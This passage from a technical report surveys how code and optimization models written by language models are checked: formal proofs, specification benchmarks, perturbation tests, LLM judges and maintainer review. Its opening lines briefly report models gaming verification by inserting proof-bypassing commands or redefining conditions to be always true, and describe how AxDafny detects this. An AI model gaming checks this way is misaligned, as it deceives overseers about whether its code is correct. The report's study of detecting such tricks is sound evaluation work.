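Fake proofs are easier to detect than the use of a simpler algorithm. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), software searches each solution for commands that bypass the proof and checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there. A language model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a condition so that it is always true.

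Breen and colleagues also measured how often verified programs were too slow. They wrote Dafny specifications for programming-contest problems, and their system produced verified solutions to 127 of the 200 easy and medium ones. They converted these solutions to Python and ran them on the contest's tests, which have time and memory limits. Of the 127, 38 passed, 83 exceeded the time limit, and 6 exceeded the memory limit, but none failed because of a wrong answer.

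That is good evidence for the specifications, though a program that times out may never reach a test that would have exposed a wrong answer. The specifications set no limit on running time, so a slow program can still satisfy them. Some of the slowness also comes from Dafny's conversion to Python.

### Correct programs without a proof

If you delete the two `invariant` lines from the loaf program, it still returns the right profit for every number of loaves, but Dafny can no longer complete the proof, so it rejects the program. AlgoVeri counts this false rejection as a failure. Even with good invariants, the solver may run out of time or return "unknown", because no procedure can decide every formula of this kind.

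DafnyBench gives a fairly direct measure of the problem. It takes 782 programs that people had already verified and removes the invariants and other hints, which a language model then has to restore. Every program is known to meet its specification, so every failure is a false rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 31.5% of the programs in a single attempt, but on only 7.3% with Breen and colleagues' repair loop.

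Verification fails much more often when a model also has to write the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three language models write specifications and hints for 500 correct C programs, with one attempt each and extended reasoning turned off. Only 18.5% of attempts verified when the models were given both the request and the program, and 22.7% when they were given only the program. Loops made verification much harder. When the models were given only the program, 61% of attempts verified for programs with no branches or loops, but only 5% for programs with nested loops.

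One problem illustrates why hiding the request helped. The task was to find how many cells a diamond has after $n$ steps if it grows by a ring of cells at each step. The program uses the formula $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the request, it wrote a step-by-step definition of the diamond, and the solver couldn't prove that the formula follows from it. The first proof shows little more than that the program computes its own formula. A proof of the second specification would have been better evidence that the program does what was requested, because that specification is closer to the request.

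### Scoring the specification

*CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grades specifications directly. A language model reads a request and writes a precondition and postcondition as Python functions, which the benchmark runs on examples of valid and invalid behaviour. A specification is correct if it accepts all the valid examples and complete if it rejects all the invalid ones. It passes if it is both. ("Correct" is narrower here than in the rest of this report, because a specification that accepts everything would count as correct.)

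Here is how four postconditions for sorting would treat possible results for the list 2, 1, 2. Only the first result is right.

| Postcondition | 1, 2, 2 | Empty list | 2, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| In order and the same length | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| A rearrangement, with each number larger than the last | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
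| A rearrangement, in order | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The first two postconditions are correct but incomplete. The third is complete but incorrect, because it doesn't allow repeated numbers. The fourth is correct and complete.

If the benchmark had no example like 0, 0, 0, the second postcondition would pass as well. Testing a specification on a finite set of examples can therefore miss errors, just as testing a program can. A proof covers every input, but the evidence that the specification is correct may rest on a few dozen examples.

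For single functions, the benchmark uses 2,494 problems from the programming site LeetCode. The site's checker supplied the correct results, and the wrong ones, about 68 per problem, came from faulty programs written by language models. For whole repositories, it uses SWE-bench Verified. A specification has to accept the project's behaviour after the developers' fix and reject the behaviour before it. For example, if an old sorting function dropped repeated numbers, the specification "the result is in order" would fail this test because it also accepts the old behaviour.

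| Language model | Task | Correct | Complete | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Functions | 82.0% | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Functions | 88.1% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repositories | 30.8% | 53.0% | 18.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Repositories | 37.4% | 57.2% | 20.2% |

The 47.0% and 20.2% were the best results among the 15 models tested, all now old. Specifications for functions were usually too loose, such as "the result is in order". Those for repositories more often rejected valid behaviour, and many failed because they couldn't find the parts of the project they needed. Some of the "complete" specifications may therefore have rejected the old behaviour only because they were broken.

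Chen, Dai and colleagues point out that the same models are much better at writing code than specifications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed 77.2% of the repository tasks but wrote acceptable specifications for about 20%. They take this as a sign that models can solve a task without fully understanding what the program should do. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a patch only has to pass the tests, while a specification also has to reject faulty behaviour in internal functions that the issue may barely describe. The researchers used a version of SWE-bench Verified with extra tests, but its overly strict tests still affect the repository scores.

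Replacing these runs with proofs makes the result depend on whether a language model can find the proofs. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models write specifications for HumanEval's 164 problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A specification passed if a language model could prove that it accepts every valid example and couldn't prove that it accepts any invalid one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 problems, or 28%.

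Experts wrote specifications for the same 164 problems, and the best model at proving could show that these accept every valid example for only 50. The score of 46 is therefore close to the most that even expert specifications could have achieved, and many of the failures probably come from missing proofs. Yang and colleagues treat a failed proof as inconclusive.

### When one model writes the specification and the program

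People who ask for a program in ordinary language rarely have a formal specification for it. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes a specification and then a program to satisfy it. The benchmark has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the researchers listed what a full specification has to cover, then used software to try to prove that the generated specification covers all of it.

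On average, 71% of the programs from four models verified, but only about 44% verified against a specification that covered the whole list. So by the software's count, nearly four in ten verified programs were proved correct only against an incomplete specification. The true share may be lower, because the software counts any specification it can't process as incomplete. The gap was widest in C, where 56% of programs verified and only 17% also had full coverage.

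Better specifications can lower the verification rate, so judging specifications by that rate alone can favor weaker ones. When Kimi-K2.7-Code first listed the requirements for each Rust problem and then wrote its specification from the list, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of programs that verified fell from 91 to 60 out of 100, probably because there was more to prove.

Proof was less of an obstacle when people wrote the specifications. Given the researchers' specifications, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs that passed verification on the first attempt for 94% of the problems.

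The risk of a false acceptance is greatest when the model sees a faulty program before it writes the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues also gave their three models 903 incorrect C programs, each with the original request and no warning that the code was wrong. Verification against a faithful specification should fail, but the models wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the programs, according to an automatic classification based on test cases. Verification also failed with most of the other specifications, often because the specifications themselves contained errors.

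Some incorrect programs verified, more often because the specification contained the same bug than because it was too weak to expose it. With GPT-5.5, 3.7% of the incorrect programs verified, compared with 25.2% of the correct ones. If half of all programs were correct, a program that verified would have an 87% chance of being correct. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the same calculation gives 61%, which is not much higher than the 50% chance without verification. These guarantees are unusually weak for a proof because the specification came from a model that had seen the code.

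*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) found similar faults in conditions that language models inserted inside correct programs. Many of these conditions were false when the program ran correctly, or so weak that faulty versions of the program also satisfied them.

### Whether generated specifications improve the code

Writing a specification first might help a language model write a better program, even without a proof. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models on 1,007 programming-contest tasks. For each task, each model wrote one program directly and another after first writing a specification. A program counted as correct if it passed the contest's tests.

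The models solved between 147 and 198 tasks without specifications, and between 1 and 10 more with them. The total gain rose to between 15 and 33 tasks, or 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, when a version of each model trained to write specifications also checked and repaired them, while the original model still wrote the code.

Across the five models, the final round of checking and repair turned 112 failures into successes, but also 73 successes into failures. All five models improved overall, though the gain for any one of them could be due to chance.

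An error in a specification can carry over into the code that a model writes from it. In one task, the program had to add up a quantity over every unbroken stretch of a list. The specification described this correctly in words, but its formula computed the quantity only once, and so did the program.

Programs with a correct specification passed the tests much more often than programs with a faulty one. For one of the DeepSeek models, 36% of the programs with a correct specification passed, compared with 17% or less for each type of faulty specification. The specifications may not have caused the difference, because an easy task is easier both to specify and to program.

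A generated specification can also help choose among finished programs. Chen, Dai and colleagues had two small Qwen models write ten programs for each LeetCode problem, along with a specification and five test inputs. They ranked the programs by how often their results satisfied the specification. For the smaller model, the top-ranked program was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a program picked at random. For the larger model, the figures were 73.9% and 71.2%.

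Both uses would probably work better if a model could tell which of its specifications were faulty. Gidey and colleagues compared the automatic checks by their strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, with their own reading of all 1,007 specifications. The model caught 296 of the 481 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 211 of the 526 good ones.

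## Checks that need no reference

A new request usually comes without a reference answer, a reference solution or tests. But the bakery's owner knows some properties that a right answer must have. For example, an extra hour of labour can't lower the best possible profit. A program that returns 12 for a four-hour day and 11 for a five-hour day is therefore wrong, even if nobody knows the right profit for either day.

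### Metamorphic testing

In software testing, an "oracle" is anything that supplies the correct result for an input. Often there is no oracle and no practical way to build one, which *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) describes as one of the most significant challenges in software testing. Metamorphic testing reduces the problem by running a program several times and comparing the results with one another. The comparison uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the output should change when the input changes in a certain way. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020) recommends building new tests from old ones that the program seems to have passed. For example, if a program calculates the profit from a day of a given length and seems to give the right answer for four hours, a tester could try five hours and check that the profit hasn't fallen.

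Wrong programs can also satisfy a relation. Doubling both of the bakery's profits should double the answer, but it also doubles the answer in every faulty bakery model described earlier. A useful relation has to hold for all correct programs and fail for a good share of the wrong ones. People usually choose relations by hand, and *Bug or not Bug?* notes that this takes a deep understanding of the program and its subject.

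### ReLoop's perturbation test

Lian and colleagues built ReLoop, a system that writes and repairs optimization code. It includes a test that works for many optimization problems. The test is based on the assumption that if a number in the request matters, a drastic change to it should change the objective value. A language model lists the constraints, costs and revenues in the request. For each one, software changes the corresponding number in the program's data and solves the optimization model again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other numbers by 0.01.

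If the value was $z^*$ before the change and is $z'$ after it, the test computes

$$r=\frac{|z'-z^*|}{|z^*|}.$$

When $r$ is below 5%, ReLoop flags the constraint or cost as probably missing and prompts the language model to repair the code. When $r$ is above 30%, or the optimization model becomes infeasible, the constraint or cost passes. ReLoop records anything in between as uncertain and doesn't request a repair.

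In the bakery example, the test cuts the cake limit from 5 to 0.005. The correct model's solution is then almost entirely loaves.

| Bakery model | Value before | Value after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 8.0 | 33% | Pass |
| Cake limit left out | 12 | 12 | 0% | Warning |
| Cake limit misread as 3 (cut to 0.003) | 11 | 8.0 | 27% | Uncertain |
| Profits swapped | 12 | 12 | 0% | Warning |
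| Correct, for a bakery that earns 2.90 per loaf | 12 | 11.6 | 3% | Warning |

The test detects the missing limit, which comparing answers on a four-hour day would miss. It also flags the model with swapped profits, but only by luck. That model's plan contains no cakes, so the cake limit has no effect, and the warning would lead the language model to look for a constraint that is already there. If the request had no cake limit, the test would miss the swapped profits, because the only numbers left to change would be the hours and the two profits, and changing any of them changes the answer.

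The last row is a false alarm. When a loaf earns almost as much as a cake, the cake limit has little effect on a correct model's result.

### What the perturbation test adds

Lian and colleagues measured the test's effect by adding it to a version of ReLoop that already had staged prompts and a repair loop for crashes. On MAMO-ComplexLP, the test raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 answers and making 2 correct ones wrong. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 60.6% to 62.6%. On RetailOpt-190, neither model's accuracy at the strict tolerance changed.

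The researchers attribute the difference to the kinds of error in each benchmark. Changing a number easily reveals a missing constraint or cost. The retail models more often had the wrong overall structure but still used every number, so changing any of them produced a plausible response.

ReLoop's safeguard may be another reason. After a repair, ReLoop restores the old code if the objective value has moved by more than 4%. This protects correct models from bad repairs but also undoes good repairs that change the value by more than that. With three rounds of repair, the value can move by about 12% at most. On IndustryOR, 47% of the values that Lian and colleagues examined were more than 10% from the reference, so the rule would have kept many of them from being corrected even if the language model had found the mistake.

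The test also depends on how the language model interprets the request. Lian and colleagues point out that the same model writes the code and lists what to test, so it may fail at both tasks together. If it leaves the cake limit out of both, no test will check for the limit.

### Relations that every correct model satisfies

Li and Hai reimplemented the threshold test and found that it flagged 54.9% of faithful models. They prove that no test with thresholds of this kind can be both useful and free of false alarms.

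One check that needs no reference tests relations that every faithful model must satisfy. The method sorts the numbers in a request by role, such as capacity, requirement, cost or reward, and derives the relations from the mathematics of optimization. For example, extra capacity can never make the best plan worse. If a model breaks one of these relations, it must use some number in a way that differs from its role in the request.

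One of the relations exposes the swapped profits. The bakery should earn at least as much if cakes make no profit as if cakes are banned, because every plan without cakes is still available and earns the same. In the correct model, both changes give a profit of 8. In the swapped model, setting the profit on cakes to zero removes the profit on loaves instead, so the best plan is four cakes, for a profit of 8. Banning cakes in that model gives four loaves and a profit of 12. Since 8 is less than 12, the model must be wrong.

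Tests that avoid false alarms miss some errors. For example, a model that leaves out the cake limit passes the test that lowering the limit can't raise profit, because its profit doesn't change. Li and Hai planted errors in correct models, and their tests detected 56.1% of the errors of the main kinds. They detected 40.4% of the faulty models that still returned the right value. No test of this type can detect a missing constraint that makes no difference on any of the data tried.

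The tests flagged none of the faithful models, but that guarantee depends on correct roles, which a language model has to assign for each new request. Li and Hai examined the flagged models that had returned the right value and traced only 23.2% of the flags to real faults in the model. Many of the others came from misread roles, and an extra consistency check removed most of those. A user who gets a warning should therefore check how the software interpreted the request before changing the model.

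### Generated tests for optimization models

A language model can also write ordinary tests from the request. These tests can't rely on variable names, because the number of cakes may be `x` in one optimization model and `cakes` in another. Zadorojniy and colleagues solve this by first having a language model define a common format for the solution in the terms of the request, such as the number of cakes and the number of loaves. They use a second prompt to get tests in that format and a third to get an optimization model to test. The whole process repeats until the optimization model passes the tests or the attempts run out.

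To see whether the tests could find errors, the researchers had a language model alter one constraint in each optimization model. In the bakery example, it might change the four hours of labour to three. They ran the process twice on each of about 100 problems. The tests caught 76% of the altered models when OpenAI's o1-preview did every step, and 69% when the older GPT-4o wrote the optimization models. With about 200 altered models in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

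These rates measure only how often the tests reject bad models. To see how the tests handle good ones, the researchers ran them on nine separately written models, all of which disagreed with the benchmark's reference solutions. On inspection, seven of the nine were correct. The tests rejected both wrong models and two of the seven correct ones. Comparing objective values with the reference would presumably have rejected all nine, so the generated tests did better here, but nine hand-picked cases can't give a reliable error rate.

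The process can also stop too early. The language model is given the tests when it writes the optimization model, so the same misreading can end up in both. Zadorojniy and colleagues judged 10 of 97 of these optimization models incorrect.

Tests of this kind can still be a rough guide to which programs to trust. In *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), language models wrote ten tests for each programming problem, and the researchers measured confidence in a program by the share of tests it passed. With Qwen3-14B on HumanEval, a correct program scored higher than a wrong one about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the figure was 73%. The results improved when the researchers combined the test score with measures of how unsure the model had been about individual words or symbols in the code and how well its plans for solving the problem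 agreed with one another.

### Language models as judges

The most flexible check is to give a language model the request and the output and ask whether they match. Such an LLM judge can in principle notice any kind of error, but it can also report errors that don't exist.

In *OptArgus*, Li and colleagues tested an automated judge on 484 optimization models that experts had confirmed as correct. When DeepSeek-V3.2 checked each model with a single prompt, it wrongly reported errors in 51.7% of them. A version that divided the work among several specialized prompts and then filtered their findings wrongly reported errors in 14.7%.

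The divided version was also better at finding real errors, but it was far from reliable. On 1,266 models with one planted error each, its first diagnosis matched the exact type of error 40.3% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the single prompt.

### How well the judges matched human reviewers

Zhang and colleagues examined more closely how far judges of Lean statements can be trusted. They accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it at least 9 out of 10 without seeing a reference translation.

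To check this rule, three reviewers graded 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. The rule agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of them (91.5%). Accepting every translation that compiled would have agreed with the majority on 53 of the 59, only one fewer, because few of the translations were wrong. Of the 53 that compiled, the reviewers considered 47 faithful.

The researchers' own tool-using agent made more mistakes, so its translations are a better test of the judges. The agent produced translations that compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%), and the judges accepted 131 of them (57.7% of all statements). Of the 67 that the judges rejected, a majority of reviewers considered 13 faithful and the other 54 wrong. Translation errors therefore account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the compilation and acceptance rates.

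An expert also reviewed 70 randomly chosen translations that the judges had accepted, and found 67 of them faithful. If those 70 were typical, the judges rejected about nine in ten of the agent's unfaithful translations and about one in ten of its faithful ones.

Human verdicts can also be wrong. One statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a matrix with no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the conditions of the generated statement but doesn't contain the identity, which makes the statement false. GPT-5.2 gave the translation 6 and Gemini gave it 10, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. In another case, both model judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a translation that a later check in Lean showed to be unfaithful.

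### How the material affects the judge

Judges can disagree more often when they have no reference. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) used two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model gpt-oss-120b, to grade 9,022 Lean statements. When they compared each statement with a reference Lean statement written for the project, they agreed 94.0% of the time, and each accepted 25.8%. When they compared each statement only with the mathematical text, they agreed 83.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b accepted 22.7%, so the choice of judge changed the overall score by about seven percentage points. Both judges ranked the tested systems in the same order.

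Accuracy can also fall on harder mathematics. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested CriticLean, a language model trained to judge Lean statements, on 200 examples from graduate textbooks. Its larger version was right 86.4% of the time on the benchmark released with it, but only 80% on graduate-level definitions and 75% on graduate-level theorems and exercises. GPT-5.2, prompted with examples from the same collection, scored 86% on the definitions and 80% on the theorems and exercises. An error rate measured on undergraduate exercises may therefore understate the error rate on more advanced work.

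### When most of the measured errors are the judge's

A judge's error rates can stay the same while its rejections become much less informative. Suppose a share $e$ of the outputs that compile are wrong, and the judge rejects a share $f$ of the right ones and accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

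The table applies this to 1,000 outputs and a judge that makes each kind of mistake 10% of the time.

| Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

In the last row, the judge rejects 10.8% of the outputs although only 1% are wrong. It would reject 10% of even a perfect translator's outputs. With a very weak translator, the judge's acceptances become unreliable instead. If 900 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, it would accept 90 wrong outputs and 90 right ones, so half of its acceptances would be wrong.

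Zhang and colleagues saw this effect when they tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two models released after GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted each model's translations of 83.3% of the statements. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, reviewed these rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked its conclusions. They classified 4 of the 54 (7%) as translation errors. Of the other 50, they attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to faults in the original statements and 7 to one or both.

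The count of 4 errors could be too low. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own translations, and the same kind of review missed about one error in six on earlier cases with human verdicts. But even if every error flagged at either stage was real, the total would be 8. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' full error rates remain unknown.

Some of the evidence against the judge, GPT-5.2, doesn't depend on another language model's opinion. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 rejected one model's translation and accepted a nearly identical one from the other model. Lean proved that the two translations were equivalent in nine of these cases. In one pair, the two translations were identical, yet GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

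Asking the same judge again helped only a little. GPT-5.2 regraded the 50 translations that the reviewers had cleared, and after five more attempts at each, it still rejected 37. Giving it the relevant definitions from Lean's library made almost no difference.

Researchers can correct an overall score if they know the judge's error rates. When a share $a$ of the compiling outputs is accepted, the true faithful share is

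$$s=\frac{a-m}{1-f-m}.$$

For the last row of the table, $a$ is 89.2% and the formula gives the right answer, 99%. But if the researchers had estimated $f$ as 9% instead of 10%, they would get 97.8% and conclude that the system made more than twice as many errors as it did. The better the system, the more precisely they need to know the judge's error rate.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

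Adding a second judge helps only if it rejects some of the wrong outputs that the first accepts. If each judge accepts 10% of wrong outputs, both will accept 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they make exactly the same mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or architecture.

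Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of judges. The judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt, and the researchers compared their choices with trusted labels. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

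Five small open models, each given two styles of prompt, made up a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a set of 400 pairs. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone, whereas the majority verdict of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

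Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it much more accurate. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and its majority was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five small models raised these figures to 3.8 judges and 91.5%, but the larger panel was still less accurate than the three models from different companies. These judges chose between two responses, so the correlations may differ when judges check a Lean statement or an optimization model.

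Zhang and colleagues' two judges also overlapped heavily. Gemini accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, so requiring both to approve removed only 17. Some of that overlap would be expected from two good judges, since most of the translations were probably faithful. But Gemini was also more lenient than GPT-5.2, which made it poorly suited to catching translations that GPT-5.2 had wrongly accepted.

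## Requirements the request leaves unsaid

Even a judge that never made a mistake would have trouble when the request leaves out a requirement, because the right verdict depends on that requirement.

Some requests are ambiguous, like the earlier one to remove duplicates from a list. Suppose the bakery's owner adds, "Leave half an hour for cleaning." The half hour could be part of the 4 hours of labour or come after them. A grader that accepts only one reading will reject some good outputs.

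Other requirements go unwritten because everyone in the field assumes them. A bakery owner who asks for a baking plan won't usually say that the number of loaves can't be negative, and a developer who asks for a page of customer orders won't usually add that strangers shouldn't be able to read it. An output that breaks such a rule looks faulty to anyone who knows the work, so it seems fair to fail it.

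But if the author never expressed a wish, such as bread for the bakery's regular customers, no reader could recover it from the request.

People will disagree about whether a request implies some requirements. For example, a baker would assume that cakes must be whole, while a programmer might wonder whether the shop sells half cakes.

### Two goals and no priorities

Ayoughi and colleagues motivate their study with a production-planning request. A company makes products from several resources. It has some of each in stock, can buy more within a budget, and pays to hold whatever it doesn't use. The request is to "maximize total sales revenue while minimizing the holding costs of unused resources".

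These goals can conflict. Suppose the bakery starts the day with 10 kilograms of flour. A cake takes 1 kilogram and sells for 3, a loaf takes 2 kilograms and sells for 2, and each kilogram left over costs 2 to store. With four hours of labour, the sensible plans are:

| Plan | Revenue | Storage cost | Revenue minus storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cakes | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 cakes, 1 loaf | 11 | 10 | 1 |
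| 2 cakes, 2 loaves | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 cake, 3 loaves | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 loaves | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Every plan that brings in more revenue also costs more to store, so no plan beats another on both goals (together they form the Pareto set). The request has no single best answer until someone decides which result matters most. The best plan is four cakes if revenue comes first, or four loaves if the owner wants the most money after paying for storage.

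The language model made that choice in the Python program that Ayoughi and colleagues show for the production-planning request. It gave revenue a priority of 1 and holding costs a priority of 0, so Gurobi finds the highest possible revenue and uses holding costs only to choose among plans that reach it. The bakery would then make four cakes, however much the flour cost to store. If both goals had the same priority, Gurobi would maximize revenue minus holding costs, and the bakery would make four loaves. The AMPL version of the same request lists the two goals one after the other without ranking them, so the plan depends on how the user has set up the solver.

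Putting revenue first is defensible, since the request mentions it first. But the program runs and the solver reports an optimal plan under either choice, so a repair loop has no error to respond to. Many supply-chain analysts would probably not notice that one digit in a function call determines whether revenue takes priority.

Ayoughi and colleagues explain that a problem with several objectives has a set of trade-offs instead of one solution, and that people usually rewrite such problems with explicit priorities so that the reference answer is unique. None of the 66 problems in the study's own data sets has this difficulty, because each has a single objective.

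When a request has a single objective, an answer that differs from the reference is much more likely to be a mistake. The bakery request has more than one possible objective. If its reference answer were 12, a program that subtracted storage costs and returned 4 would fail, even though the request supports that answer equally well.

It also means the scores for executability and correctness apply only to requests whose priorities someone has already settled. They can't measure whether a language model detects that a ranking is missing, or whether it then asks the user for one, states the one it assumed or picks one without saying so. Requests with competing goals are probably common in supply-chain planning, where holding less stock saves money but makes shortages more likely.

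A benchmark could include such requests by storing a reference answer for each reasonable reading. It could also check whether any other plan beats the output on both goals. This check would catch a plan that makes three cakes and leaves an hour idle, because a fourth cake would raise revenue and use up flour.

### How DevIntent builds an unstated intent

Haing, Vidra and Setty did the opposite in DevIntent, deliberately making requests incomplete. In their experiment, covered earlier with other hidden tests, more than half of the programs that passed the visible tests failed a hidden one. The meaning of that result depends on how they decided what the developer intended.

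Each of the 49 shortened requests has one visible test for the requirements that remain and up to three hidden tests for those the researchers deleted. The language model receives the ambiguous request and the visible test, then writes five programs.

A test meant to be passable can easily reveal or depend on a deleted requirement. Two rounds of checks found faults in 11 of the 49 problems, including visible tests that no program could pass without following a hidden rule. After corrections, the reference programs passed every test, so correct code can satisfy the hidden rules.

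Suppose $s_i$ of the programs for problem $i$ pass the visible test and $v_i$ of those fail at least one hidden test. The published rate of intent violations is the average over the $N$ problems with at least one passing program:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_i}{s_i}.$$

Each problem counts equally, however many of its programs passed. If one problem has five passing programs that all break a hidden rule, and another has one passing program that follows its rules, the rate is 50%, even though five of the six programs break a rule.

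The 95% confidence intervals for this rate are 40.4% to 68.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50.0% to 76.5% for GPT-4.1. They overlap too much for the experiment to establish which model does better. Claude's programs for a given problem nearly always succeeded or failed together, so its rate comes almost entirely from the roughly 25 problems, out of 47, where it broke a hidden rule every time.

The rate therefore depends heavily on which requirements the researchers deleted. Two of the problems have the same hidden rule, that the results must be in ascending order, and the models had no more information about the developer's wishes in one case than in the other. All of the programs for finding a number's prime factors followed the rule, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. But when the request was for the unique elements of a list, every program that passed the visible test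 broke the rule.

Another ambiguous request is for a sorted copy of a list of numbers. The full version requires ascending order if the sum of the first and last numbers is odd, and descending order if it is even. This rule is as hard to guess as the earlier one about reversing text with no letters. All five programs sorted the list in ascending order every time, as almost any programmer would.

The "intent" behind these requests is text that the researchers removed, and no developer with a real need helped decide what the requests meant. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that the intent reflects one annotator's judgment, and they offer the rate as a way to compare models, not as an absolute measure of correctness.

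Deleting text leaves no dispute about what the missing requirement was, but it probably removes the wrong things. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, such as sorting a list they plan to read. Someone who wanted the order to depend on whether a sum was odd would almost certainly write that down, knowing that nobody could guess it. So the experiment shows that language models don't follow rules they haven't been given, but it gives little evidence of how often they disappoint people who write ordinary requests.

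### Rules that a field can write down

Assumed requirements are easier to test fairly, because experts can agree on them and write them down once for many requests. *EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026) does this for plugins that add features to educational software. A plugin can return the right feedback to a student and still send out data that identifies the student or use permissions it doesn't need, and ordinary functional tests often miss such faults.

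Kadir wrote specifications for 30 plugins and planted 1,440 faults in working versions of them. One set of checks consisted of a build, functional tests, a security scan and rules about outside software. Adding rules specific to the field and a trial run in an isolated environment raised the share of faults detected by 74.7 percentage points. The full set rejected none of 120 sound plugins.

Those figures mainly show that the checks enforce the rules Kadir wrote, since the planted faults came from the same specifications. When two language models wrote 600 new plugins, none passed the first stage of checks. The study therefore can't show how often working generated code breaks a rule that the field takes for granted.

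### Asking the people who maintain the code

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge", into a software project, are best placed to know its unwritten rules. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

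Five language models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 patches (56%) passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers reviewed those 265 and 31 that failed. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and estimated that the maintainers would have merged about 21% of the 475.

Maintainers don't always agree, though, so some of those rejections may have been a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved 68% of them. METR divided the merge rate for AI-written patches by this figure, which raised it from 21% to about 31%. After the adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test-based scores.

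Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes about as often as good human ones. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 17 to 30 points. Reviewers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which would make the 68% too high and overstate the gap. But the gap is too wide for these problems to account for all of it.

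The gap doesn't seem to come only from maintainers being fussy about final details either. They also rated how far each patch had got towards being mergeable. The results were very similar when METR counted a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainers rated it above 80%.

Some evidence supported counting failed patches as rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches across 27 tasks, and METR found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The audits of overly strict tests would suggest more such cases, but maintainers apply a higher standard than those audits did. They can reject a patch for its style even if it is correct and failed only because a test was unfair.

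### Failed function and poor style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches contained bugs or didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. The tests missed these errors in behaviour, so these patches were false acceptances. Other patches were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards, though they may have done exactly what the issue asked.

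The 24-point gap includes both, so it isn't an estimate of how often the tests accept wrong code. Wang, Pradel and Liu studied weak tests in the same benchmark, and their figure of about 6 percentage points is closer to such an estimate, although they examined different systems.

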